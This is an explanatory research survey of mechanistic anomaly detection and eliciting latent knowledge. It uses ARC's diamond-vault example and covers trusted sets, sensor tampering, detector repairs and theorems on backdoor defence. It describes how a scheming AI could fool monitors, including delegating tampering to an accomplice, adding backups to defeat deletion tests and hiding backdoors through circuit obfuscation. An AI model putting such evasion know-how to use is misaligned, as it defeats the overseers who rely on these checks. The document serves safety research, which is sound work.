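A good enough trusted set may still be possible. The rule tolerates some tampering, and a developer may be able to collect cases in a sealed laboratory where physical checks are easy, such as taking the diamond out each morning and testing it. That would expose a swapped or stolen diamond even if the footage looked convincing. Such checks work less well for outcomes that take years to appear or are too dangerous to stage.

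The owner also has to maintain the trusted set. Xu gave Filan the example of a system with five cameras that gains a sixth. The old trusted set defines normality in terms of five cameras, so by default the AI would ignore the new one when choosing actions. To include it, the owner needs new trusted cases in which all six cameras show the truth, which the original five could help check. Xu thought this should work if changes were gradual, although he had not studied it. If the owner replaced every camera at once, none of the familiar ones would be left to check the new set.

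### What a reporter needs from its data

Eliciting latent knowledge also needs correctly judged cases. The reporter's training cases can include tampering, but only if the labellers recognise it. Including tampering gives the reporter examples where the answer is "no", as well as examples where it is "yes".

Tampering that labellers miss does more damage, because training then rewards the human simulator for copying their mistake. Christiano and colleagues accept that their method requires, in some sense, zero systematic error. They consider a case where labellers must give a billion answers without a mistake, and think realistic levels of care might achieve an error rate of one in a billion.

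They also describe ways to make errors rarer or less harmful:

- The training procedure can compare the reporter's answer with an alternative, and penalise it only if a person is confident that it is worse. Arbitrary differences in how people phrase or round their answers then no longer count against an honest reporter.
- A second AI can point out how the labeller might be wrong. Labellers will often become unsure and decline to judge, which is fine if enough confident answers remain.
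- A reporter that learns from fewer examples leaves less room for mistakes. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable.
- Developers can search for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, then relabel them or throw them out.

Because of these options, Christiano and colleagues regard bad data as a less fundamental obstacle than the fact that the two reporters do equally well in training, which would be true even with perfect labels. A training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a small amount of error. This tolerance plays a role similar to that of $\varepsilon$, but nobody can say how large it is until such a method exists.

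Anomaly detection may handle undetected tampering better than eliciting latent knowledge does. Suppose one camera trick fools every inspector and appears in 0.5% of a million cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the explanation separates the trick from everything else, the detector still flags it. The same cases would give a reporter 5,000 false labels, all of which favour the human simulator. If the trick appears in 2% of cases, the detector misses it but can still flag a different trick, whereas a reporter that has learned to simulate people will miss every trick that fools them.

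Leaving out cases that people aren't sure about causes more trouble for a trusted set than for a reporter's training data. Someone training a reporter can drop these cases and rely on the reporter to generalise from the rest. If they are dropped from a trusted set, any harmless mechanism that appeared only in them will count as abnormal, so being more careful about what goes into the set leads to more false alarms.

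| | Anomaly detection must assume | Eliciting latent knowledge must assume |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | Bad reasons have a combined share below a known $\varepsilon$. | Confident labels are almost never wrong in a systematic way. |
| **Coverage** | Every harmless mechanism that the owner wants to use has a share above $\varepsilon$. | The labelled cases are varied enough for an honest reporter to generalise. |
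| **Beyond the data** | The explanation separates good reasons from bad ones. | Training favours the direct translator when both reporters fit. |

Both approaches thus need mostly the same work to certify data, and the reporter's data may have to meet a stricter standard of correctness. Only anomaly detection has the coverage requirement. Of the 10,000 plans considered earlier, 1,000 were safe by new mechanisms, of which there were perhaps ten. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the detector would pass all 1,000 under the $\varepsilon$ rule only if each of the ten mechanisms made up more than 1% of an already certified set. Xu's inspection loop is less demanding, because one correct approval adds a mechanism to the list, however rare it is. A reporter that generalised honestly could accept all 1,000 plans without a prior example of any of the ten mechanisms.

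## Situations with no normal precedent

The trusted set may contain nothing like the defence needed in a new situation, so the detector can flag that defence as anomalous. In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano described such false alarms as much more severe than those caused by the choice of $\varepsilon$.

### A defence that nobody has needed before

Christiano illustrates the problem with a small causal graph. The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it, or if a clever defence stops the thief. A camera and a pressure plate under the diamond then give their usual readings, but they also do so if a robber tampers with them. With $\lor$ for "or", the graph amounts to

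$$\text{diamond safe} = \text{no theft} \lor \text{defence}, \qquad \text{usual readings} = \text{diamond safe} \lor \text{tampering}.$$

Suppose the trusted set consists of 1,000 nights on which nobody tries to steal the diamond. The absence of a thief explains the readings on all of them, without any need to include defence or tampering in the explanation. When a thief arrives, that explanation covers neither a plan to trap the thief nor a plan to fake the footage. The detector therefore flags both plans, even if the predictor clearly represents the difference between them. Christiano wrote that anomaly detection "may work too well" here, because it flags a creative solution as readily as tampering.

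Adding attempted thefts to the trusted set helps only with defences that work like the ones in it. David Matolcsi gives a more extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). No trusted case contains nanobots, but a robber builds a swarm of them and they grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle and still exclude sensor tampering.

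His colleagues agreed that cases like this would cause false alarms, but they disagreed about how strange a case had to be. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill. Others thought it would take something more outlandish, provided the AI was otherwise benign. Matolcsi wasn't sure this disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm to make predictions about.

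How often a new mechanism is needed also depends on the task. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, argued that in the typical important case, people want the AI to do something for an unusual reason. Guarding a diamond means keeping things as they are, but a cure for an untreatable cancer has to work in a way no earlier treatment did. The trusted set therefore can't contain an example of the cure working normally.

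Christiano gave three reasons for pursuing the method despite its false alarms. One was that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. Another was that overseers could examine flagged cases if the aim is to catch a deceptive model. The most important was that he saw plausible ways to remove the false alarms. The first two reasons only make false alarms tolerable, which isn't enough for eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano considered it "absolutely necessary" there to generalise out of distribution, to cases unlike those in training, so the method would work for that purpose only if the false alarms were removed.

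### Deciding what has to be normal

A capable AI might handle many new events with the mechanisms it already uses. Xu told Filan that an AI journalist covering its first coup could still look at the pictures, describe them and send off the story, as it does with any other news. A detector should flag the AI only if the AI switches to another way of working, such as making things up.

Filan doubted that this would go far enough, because a military AI facing its first mutiny, or a person learning chess, is doing something familiar only at a very high level of abstraction. At that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing what it always did when it takes that chance. Xu called this an extremely valid objection. Matolcsi later described the same trade-off, in which a narrow definition of "the usual reasons" leads to false alarms, while a broad one may cover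 a scheming model's betrayal.

Xu suggests applying the detector to only part of the system instead. In his example, a policy chooses an action, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and an image model checks the forecast for a diamond. Filan imagined the devil turning up and making the AI play chess for the diamond. The policy would have to choose chess moves for the first time, so a detector covering all three parts might flag the plan. Leaving out the policy removes that anomaly, but the predictor's forecast that the diamond will stay depends on the AI winning a game, whereas in training it depended on the AI building walls. Xu accepted that this was probably a different mechanism too.

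He therefore wants to narrow the comparison again, to the path from the diamond to the camera. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but the diamond itself can be present for any reason, including a game of chess. Christiano made the same distinction in his reply to Vaniver on the Alignment Research Center's post, where he said a patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to stay healthy for the normal reason.

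To apply this, the detector needs a way to find the diamond within the predictor's computation. A camera reading comes at the end of a long causal chain, and nothing marks which step corresponds to the diamond being safe. If the camera is the only sensor, Christiano doesn't think the problem can be fixed. With two sensors, the detector can look for the earliest point where their causal histories overlap. After a quiet night or a successful defence, the camera and the pressure plate give their readings because the diamond is safe, while tampering produces those readings whether or not it is.

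### Two sensors with a shared cause

Xu explained the idea to Filan using the example of a camera and a scale. A diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor registers a diamond half the time. Both register one in about 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if the readings were independent, because the same diamond affects both.

Covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, captures the difference. With $C$ for the camera registering a diamond and $W$ for the scale doing so,

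$$\text{Cov}(C, W) = P(C \text{ and } W) - P(C)\,P(W) = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25.$$

The presence of the diamond has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so it accounts for all of the covariance.

Real sensors also make mistakes, which Xu calls noise. Suppose each sensor falsely registers a diamond in 1 of every 1,000 cases without a diamond, and that these errors are independent. Both sensors then make this error in 1 of every million such cases. Since half of all cases contain a diamond, joint errors also make up about 1 in a million of the cases in which both sensors register a diamond.

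Xu requires an explanation to cover 99.9% of the model's behaviour on the trusted set. Any such explanation has to include the link from the diamond to both sensors at once, because that link produces almost every joint reading. It can leave out joint errors, since this costs it only a millionth of the total. When a new plan leads to both sensors registering a diamond, the detector searches for a set of mechanisms that

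- covers 99.9% of the model's behaviour on the trusted set;
- accounts for the camera's reading and the scale's reading in the new case, each taken separately; and
- does not account for the two readings occurring together.

If such a set exists, the detector flags the plan. The table compares two plans that have no precedent, one to build a wall and one to manipulate both sensors.

| | Build a wall | Manipulate both sensors |
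|---|---|---|
| **What explains each reading separately** | The wall stops the thief, and the diamond affects the sensor. | A separate manipulation of each sensor. |
| **What explains the joint reading** | The diamond affects both sensors at once. | Both manipulations happen at once. |
| **Can an explanation leave this out?** | No. It accounts for nearly all joint readings on the trusted set. | Yes. It hardly ever happens on the trusted set. |
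| **Verdict** | normal | abnormal |

The wall passes because each sensor's reading has to be explained, and the explanation has to include the wall. Without it, the thief would take the diamond and neither sensor would register it. Because the wall keeps the diamond in place, the familiar link from the diamond to both sensors explains the rest of the readings.

One step looks like a logical mistake, and Xu admitted that it sounds absurd. The rule allows an explanation to include the camera registering a diamond and the scale registering a diamond without including both registering one, even though that follows immediately. The rule therefore needs a kind of explanation that doesn't include every obvious deduction. Heuristic arguments might provide this, since they treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection.

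Christiano was thinking of cumulant propagation, which calculates averages, variances, covariances and similar statistics for each step of a computation from those of the step before. The connection between two manipulations is then a separate term that an explanation can omit. He thought the repair looked plausible for simple explanations of this sort. But he had mostly set it aside until the Center knew more about how explanations would work in general, and he told Vaniver he was more confident in the choice of research topic than in this strategy.

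Filan pointed out that tampering can also have a shared cause. If an AI wants both sensors to register a diamond and is good at achieving what it wants, its intention explains both readings. Xu replied that the intention doesn't produce the readings by itself, so a sufficiently detailed explanation has to describe how the AI's action works, and that action still manipulates the camera in one way and the scale in another. He said he wasn't sure how accurate this answer was. In Christiano's version, the robber's decision to tamper is already a shared cause, and the explanation omits only its contribution to the covariance. That contribution is negligible on the trusted set as long as tampering is rare there.

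A good replica is a harder case for the repair. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks and weighs the same. The two readings still have a real shared cause, which is an object on the scale that looks and weighs like a diamond. The trusted cases contain the same link, because the real diamond is also such an object. The repaired detector allows the diamond to be there "for any reason", so it could also pass the replica. The original detector would flag the swap because the object got there in a new way.

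The owner could add a sensor that responds to a property the fake lacks, such as the pattern of flaws inside the stone. All three causal histories would then meet at a point closer to the real diamond. Christiano considers two sensors only the simplest case, because the real world has a much richer set of relationships for picking out a fact. But each new sensor excludes only the fakes it can distinguish from the original.

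### Five levers

In Xu's next example for Filan, a robber is coming, which never happened in training, and the AI has five levers that cost one dollar each to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors, whether or not there is a diamond. The example shows why the owner needs to distinguish building the wall from tampering with the sensors. It assumes that the predictor forecasts honestly.

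| Levers flipped | Cost | Both sensors on? | Diamond | Original detector | Repaired detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No | Stolen | not needed | not needed |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Yes | Stolen | flags | flags |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Yes | Safe | flags | passes |

A planner that looks for the easiest way to turn on both sensors will choose the fourth and fifth levers and lose the diamond. The levers have 32 possible settings, of which 11 turn on both sensors, and only four of those 11 include the wall. A planner that picked one of the 11 at random would lose the diamond 64% of the time.

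The original detector protects the owner from this mistake but leaves no way to save the diamond. It flags all 11 settings because the trusted set contains neither walls nor manipulated sensors, and every other setting visibly loses the diamond. The repaired detector allows the three-dollar wall, which saves the diamond for one dollar more than it costs to fake its safety.

Xu thought it didn't really matter whether the AI also flipped the last two levers while building the wall, but the rule as he described it would probably flag that five-dollar plan. The fourth lever explains one reading and the fifth explains the other, so an explanation of the readings can leave out the wall, and then nothing in it connects the two. This is a false alarm, because the diamond is safe. It is harmless when the same wall can be built for three dollars, but such a false alarm could matter if a good plan affected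 the sensors as a side effect.

### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi left the Center, researchers there were discussing a related idea, which he calls the fragility of sensor tampering. If an AI does only half the work of faking a scene, the sensor readings will conflict. If it does only half the work of protecting the diamond, the diamond may be lost, but all the sensors will then show that it is gone. Matolcsi regards Christiano's two-sensor proposal as a precursor of this idea.

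The owner could test a plan by deleting some of its actions and running the predictor again, and would reject the plan if any smaller version led to contradictory sensor readings. Suppose the plan is to flip the fourth and fifth levers. Without the fifth, the predictor forecasts that one sensor will register a diamond and the other won't, so the owner would reject the plan. Now suppose the plan is to build the wall, which takes three levers. If any of them is deleted, the wall isn't built, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors show that it is gone. Every smaller version of this plan leads to readings that agree, so the plan would pass. The owner wouldn't need a trusted case that resembled the defence.

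Matolcsi called the idea clever and thought that something like it might be useful in some cases, but he raised four objections.

**Nobody knows how to carry it out in a principled way.** Deleting half the sentences of a plan would be easy if it were written in English, but the plans of concern may be in an internal code that no human can read. The hope was that a good explanation of the AI's behaviour would show what to delete. Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal for this, and it seemed to him that the Center had added the idea after realising that the original method failed in new situations. He was more enthusiastic about cruder experiments, such as deleting parts of the input at random or adding noise to the AI's internal activity, then looking for signs of tampering. These experiments may be useful without any heuristic arguments.

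The number of smaller plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion subsets. This worried Matolcsi less, because he expected some efficient search to work. For example, deleting one action at a time takes only 50 forecasts, and finds the contradiction if some step is essential for faking one sensor and irrelevant to the other. An AI could defeat this method by including a backup for every step, so the search would have to delete several actions together.

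**The AI can delegate the tampering.** Suppose a sixth lever calls an accomplice who fakes both readings. Both sensors register a diamond if the plan includes this lever, and neither does if it doesn't, so no version of the plan gives contradictory readings. The proposed answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include the accomplice faking each sensor's reading, and deleting just one of these two acts would reveal the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on many facts, such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether deleting gravity from the explanation would make the readings contradictory.

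The thief may also tamper with the cameras, so an honest AI might have to protect both the diamond and every camera. If someone deletes half of the AI's actions, the thief can fake the undefended cameras while the others keep working. The pictures would then contradict each other, and the test would reject the honest plan. According to Matolcsi, the Center acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He considered it somewhat serious, but less worrying than not knowing how to implement any of the proposal.

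The last two objections show that the test can pass dishonest plans as well as reject honest ones. Both errors become more likely as the setting becomes more difficult. An AI must be able to deal with people to hire an accomplice, and protecting the cameras is necessary only when the thief can fake them.

### When the sensors themselves change

The repair identifies the diamond by how it affects a particular set of sensors, so improving those sensors can cause problems. Filan imagined two people watching camera feeds to check that everyone is well. A helpful AI might keep the watchers from falling ill, make them more attentive or help them talk to each other. Any of these could change how often their reports agree. He also suspected that almost anything good an AI did, such as making electronics more reliable, might improve some sensor.

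Xu wasn't sure whether the detector would flag such improvements. His fallback was for AI systems only to protect people from threats, while people design any better sensors themselves. He also suggested replacing sensors gradually, with a new trusted set each time, as with the sixth camera.

A new trusted set makes the upgraded sensors part of what is normal, but it can also weaken the repair. Suppose the two watchers err independently, each in one of every 1,000 cases where something is wrong. Both are then wrong in about one in a million such cases. If they begin to confer, and each always adopts the other's mistakes, both are wrong in about one in 500. If good news is true half the time, joint mistakes now make up 0.2% of the cases in which both watchers report it. Xu's 99.9% rule allows an explanation to leave out only 0.1%, so joint mistakes become part of the normal explanation, and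 a plan that relies on them can pass. Better communication may therefore make the watchers less useful as a pair, even if it makes them more accurate overall.

An honest reporter would avoid much of this maintenance because its answer depends on what the predictor represents about the diamond, not on which cameras show it. Developers would still have to retrain the predictor to forecast what a new camera would show, and check that the reporter could still read the predictor's internal state.

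### A slower model as the standard

The Center often works with a simpler problem that does have a standard for new situations, which Matolcsi calls "safe distillation". Developers have a trusted model, $T$, that reasons slowly, and they train a smarter model, $U$, to solve the same tasks much faster. They worry that $U$ may give good answers only during training. In this problem, an anomaly is any case in which $U$ acts differently from how $T$ would, and the detector has to find these cases in about the time $U$ takes, without running $T$.

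This definition applies even to the nanobots. If $T$ would also have built a swarm, then building one is normal, however little it resembles the training cases. But the definition is limited by $T$'s competence, so it doesn't help with a defence that $T$ could not find or assess even with unlimited time.

Anomalies can be hard to detect even when we know what counts as one. Matolcsi gives the example of a strong chess program as $U$ and minimax, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation, as $T$. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's neural activity to parts of the exhaustive search. He is similarly pessimistic about more realistic pairs, such as a model that answers immediately and one that reasons at length or searches the internet. He concludes that assuming a slow, reliable model exists helps little, and that researchers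 would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples.

### One answer or all of them

With a working repair, a flag would come to mean that the diamond is not safe. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the detector would pass the 8,900 familiar plans and the 1,000 that are safe by a new mechanism, and flag only the 100 that tamper. The owner would no longer lose good plans, and would have all the information a reporter could provide about whether the diamond is safe.

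Other questions would each need their own sensors. At least two sensors must respond to the relevant fact, they must rarely be wrong together, and the trusted set must include cases where they were right. An owner could probably meet these conditions for "Is there an intruder in the building?" with a motion sensor and a microphone. Questions such as "Which part of this plan is most likely to fail?" are harder because no pair of instruments registers the answer. The predictor may still represent the answer, in which case a reporter could give it.

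Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, thought the answer to "Is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason behind it even when the treatment is new. He was less hopeful about designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. Nobody has built one, so there are no trusted readings from a working sphere. The owner could ask for electricity to arrive for the normal reason, since electricity has arrived before, but this check would cover only one of the things people might want to know about the design.

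The repair would therefore recover answers one at a time, for facts that people already know how to measure in more than one way. This is less than full ELK but close to what selecting plans requires, since most outcomes people care about (whether someone is alive, for instance) leave many independent traces. Extending the method from two sensors to the whole network of concepts that Christiano wanted a reporter to discuss would require further research.

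### What researchers at the Center expect

In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing". If the approach worked at all, he expected it to work in new situations as well as familiar ones, because there seemed to be many avenues to try. He thought a method that worked only in familiar situations would still catch some or all deceptive models, but its form of ELK would be limited to cases like those in training and would not be very useful.

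Xu and Matolcsi both considered failure likely, but they differed about what would follow from an initial success. Xu was mainly unsure whether anyone could make sense of mechanisms at all. Matolcsi thought that even if someone could, separating new defences from tampering might remain impossible, and he never understood why the Center believed that a suitable line between them had to exist. He also wrote that having no picture of the algorithms worried him more than any single obstacle. Their difference is one of judgement, since neither had an experiment or a proof to support his expectation.

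Researchers at the Center have since replied to Matolcsi in the comments on a companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that seemed most serious, and wrote that Christiano still seemed to think the Center could resolve all these objections. The researcher offered no solution and described a short-term focus on heuristic arguments for neural networks.

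Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that his main task for six months would be to advance the search for mechanistic explanations and their use against misalignment. That year, a commenter who was also "back at ARC" gave Matolcsi a longer reply. The commenter said the Center had once expected to accept some facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, without explaining them, which raised the worry that it might have to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. The Center now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to treat only facts about the outside data as given.

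If this succeeds, it would supply the explanations that every version of the repair requires, but it would not by itself show which new mechanisms are harmless. The 2026 reply doesn't discuss the nanobots or the drill. The commenter agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI to do a job, nobody can be sure that the new one is aligned. The Center plans to offer the first AI the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers, with no guarantee that they will be enough.

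In *A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its research, the author says he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD [mechanistic anomaly detection] would work" and doubts that anyone else at the Center could spell it out, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

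## Theorems on detection and abstention

Nobody has defined mechanistic anomaly detection precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. But researchers have proved theorems about simpler problems that involve spotting unfamiliar cases or declining to judge them. Together, these results show what a detector can achieve with different kinds of information.

### A guarantee for any test cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a learner that trains on cases from one distribution, $P$, and is tested on cases from another, $Q$. It has to learn a rule, $f$, that labels every case yes or no. The training labels are correct, but $Q$ can be any distribution, including one chosen by an adversary. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of cases it will classify, and abstains on the rest.

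Chow's rule for abstaining requires the probability of an error, which nobody knows for an arbitrary $Q$. Goldwasser and colleagues instead limit two rates:

$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

The first is the share of test cases that the learner gets wrong. The second is the share of familiar cases on which it abstains, which is needed because a learner that never answers makes no errors.

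The guarantee depends on how flexible the learner's class of rules is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, $d$, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule is an interval on a line, with "yes" inside and "no" outside. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points "yes", "no", "yes" in that order, so $d = 2$.

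If $f$ belongs to the class and the learner has $n$ labelled cases from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled cases from $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{rej}_P \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \text{err}_Q \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with a million cases of each type and $\delta$ at 5%, the learner errs on at most 3.1% of test cases and abstains on at most 1.5% of familiar ones. This holds even if $P$ and $Q$ do not overlap.

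The guarantee requires a lot of data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can make the sum of the two rates shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Cutting the sum to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many cases, compared with ten times as many when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. If $d$ is a billion, as it might be for a large neural network, reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to 1% would take about three quadrillion labelled cases.

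The theorem also sets no fixed limit on how often the learner abstains on new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues can bound that rate only relative to the rate on familiar cases, and one of their bounds is

$$\text{rej}_Q \le \text{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{\text{TV}},$$

where the last term, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A learner could therefore abstain on every unprecedented defence of the diamond and still satisfy the theorem.

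### Why the learner needs the test cases

The learner needs the unlabelled test cases before it chooses $S$. Almost every classifier makes a mistake somewhere, and an adversary who finds one can fill the test set with copies of it. A learner that chose $S$ in advance may have no basis for excluding that case, which can look ordinary on its own. If the learner receives the whole batch, it can detect that many cases are concentrated where it had little or no training data.

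As an example with intervals, suppose every training point is labelled "no". The "yes" interval, if there is one, must lie in a gap between training points, but the learner can't tell which gap. If it abstained in all of them, it would abstain on almost every future case. If it has the test points, it can instead answer "no" in each gap that contains at most $k$ of them and abstain in the rest. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most $k$ mistakes.

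For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron. It trains $h$, then searches for another rule that agrees with $h$ on all the training cases but disagrees on many test cases. The learner abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search repeats until no remaining rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test cases. The true rule is always a candidate, so the search continues as long as $h$ makes more errors than that. The algorithm resembles Christiano's rule for the trusted set, which looks for an explanation that covers the normal cases but fails on the new one.

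Rejectron could in principle protect the owner of the vault from a bad reporter. Suppose training has produced the human simulator. If the test batch contains enough plans whose tampering would fool a person, the search will find a rule whose answers differ from the simulator's, such as the direct translator, and the reporter will abstain. The owner avoids many false assurances that the diamond is safe, but doesn't learn where it is.

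This would require error-free labels and a class of rules that includes the translator. If even the best rule is wrong in a fraction $\eta$ of cases, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. An error rate of 0.08% already puts that limit at 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simple version that uses no labels to decide when to abstain. They trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then added either capitals or thousands of barely altered copies of misclassified letters to the test set. The algorithm could keep errors low while abstaining mostly on the added cases. It abstained in the same way on both kinds, although the capitals were harmless and the copies were an attack. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that doesn't use the test set, did well with the capitals but failed on the copies.

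### What normal cases leave undetermined

A trusted set may contain only normal cases. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learner can detect cases from another distribution without having seen any during training. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one.

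They call detection learnable if some algorithm $A$ gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training sample $S$ grows. For every combination of normal and abnormal distributions, $D$, that might arise, it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

where $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of detector $h$ and $n$ is the number of training cases. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for every $D$.

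Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if $D$ can be anything, because normal and abnormal cases may overlap. For example, suppose half of all future cases are abnormal, and one particular input makes up 10% of the normal cases. In one world, abnormal cases never look like that input, so the best detector passes it and makes no errors. In another, every abnormal case looks exactly like it, so the best detector flags it and is wrong 5% of the time. The training data are the same in both worlds, however many normal cases they include. A detector that flags the input has an error rate five percentage points higher than necessary in the first world, and one that passes it has a rate 45 points higher in the second.

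Preventing overlap between normal and abnormal cases isn't always enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of just 10 by 10 pixels has more than $10^{240}$ possible versions, and the definition of learnability sets no minimum speed at which the detector must improve. They also find that detection is learnable when abnormal images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

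*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one guarantee cover every distribution. Several of the negative results then become positive, but detection still isn't always learnable, even without overlap.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a detector measures. Suppose the normal cases are pictures of birds and the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. A detector that doesn't measure beaks will miss the anomalies. One that measures everything will also pick up ordinary variation in pose, species and background, which can hide the difference in beaks. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) finds that, in a simplified setting with normally distributed attributes, the gap between the true and false positive rates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$,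 where $d$ is now the number of attributes.

Suppose a detector scores each case by adding up its squared deviations from the average, measured in standard deviations. An anomaly that shifts one attribute by five standard deviations adds 25 to the score. Across ordinary cases with $d$ attributes, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 10 for 50 attributes and 100 for 5,000. The anomaly therefore stands out by 2.5 standard deviations with 50 attributes, but by only 0.25 with 5,000.

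Hoshen's paper is a perspective piece, and the $1/\sqrt{d}$ result doesn't limit every detector. A detector that checked each of the 5,000 attributes separately, and flagged any value at least five standard deviations from the mean, would catch about half of these anomalies with a false alarm rate of roughly 0.3%. This works only because the anomaly is concentrated in one attribute. The detector therefore relies on a prior assumption about what anomalies look like, and Hoshen's main claim is that a detector needs such an assumption.

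Mechanistic anomaly detection also assumes in advance that tampering makes the model produce its forecast in a different way. Xu's proposal to examine only the path from the diamond to the camera narrows the search further, much as Hoshen would narrow a search to beaks. The impossibility results therefore don't rule the method out, but normal data alone can't show that its assumption is true.

### A game with a hidden trigger

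*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem closer to mechanistic anomaly detection, in which the detector can inspect the model. The paper defines the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, using a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
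2. A trigger, $x^*$, is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, $f^*$, also from $\mathcal{F}$. It has to differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can see its output on random inputs, but doesn't have the original for comparison.

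The trigger has to be random. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make it the special input of $f$, then choose an $f^*$ with a different special input. The defender would receive an ordinary-looking function and an input on which it outputs 0, as in most games without a backdoor, and could only guess whether the function had a backdoor.

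With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore does well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender can win by training a replacement on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples of what the received function does, then comparing the two functions on the suspicious input. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this takes about 200,000 examples. At least 80% of the time, none of them will be an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The replacement then learns only from behaviour that $f$ and $f^*$ share, so it will usually predict what $f$ would have done. The defender repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote. With $d = 10$ and enough votes, the defender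 wins at least 99.98% of the time. If the backdoor affects 1% of inputs instead, the same proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This game has only two possible outputs, so a defender who correctly flags that $f^*$ is giving the wrong one also knows the right one. The owner of the vault can't make this inference, because an unfamiliar mechanism may still give the right output. In the game, by contrast, any departure from $f$ counts as a backdoor, even if it is an improvement.

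### Defenders with limited time

The voting strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm can learn the class from random examples in polynomial time, the defender can use it in the voting strategy and still win. But learning isn't always necessary, because they construct a class that is easy to defend but too hard to learn, in a model where programs can consult a shared random function.

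No efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs, under two standard cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient algorithm can scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. To insert the backdoor, the attacker changes the output on the trigger alone and scrambles the circuit again. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because the backdoor affects only one of $2^n$ inputs.

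Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no checks, allow a much faster defence. The defender follows the input to the end of its branch and flags it if the branch is too long. This takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no examples, provided all inputs are equally likely.

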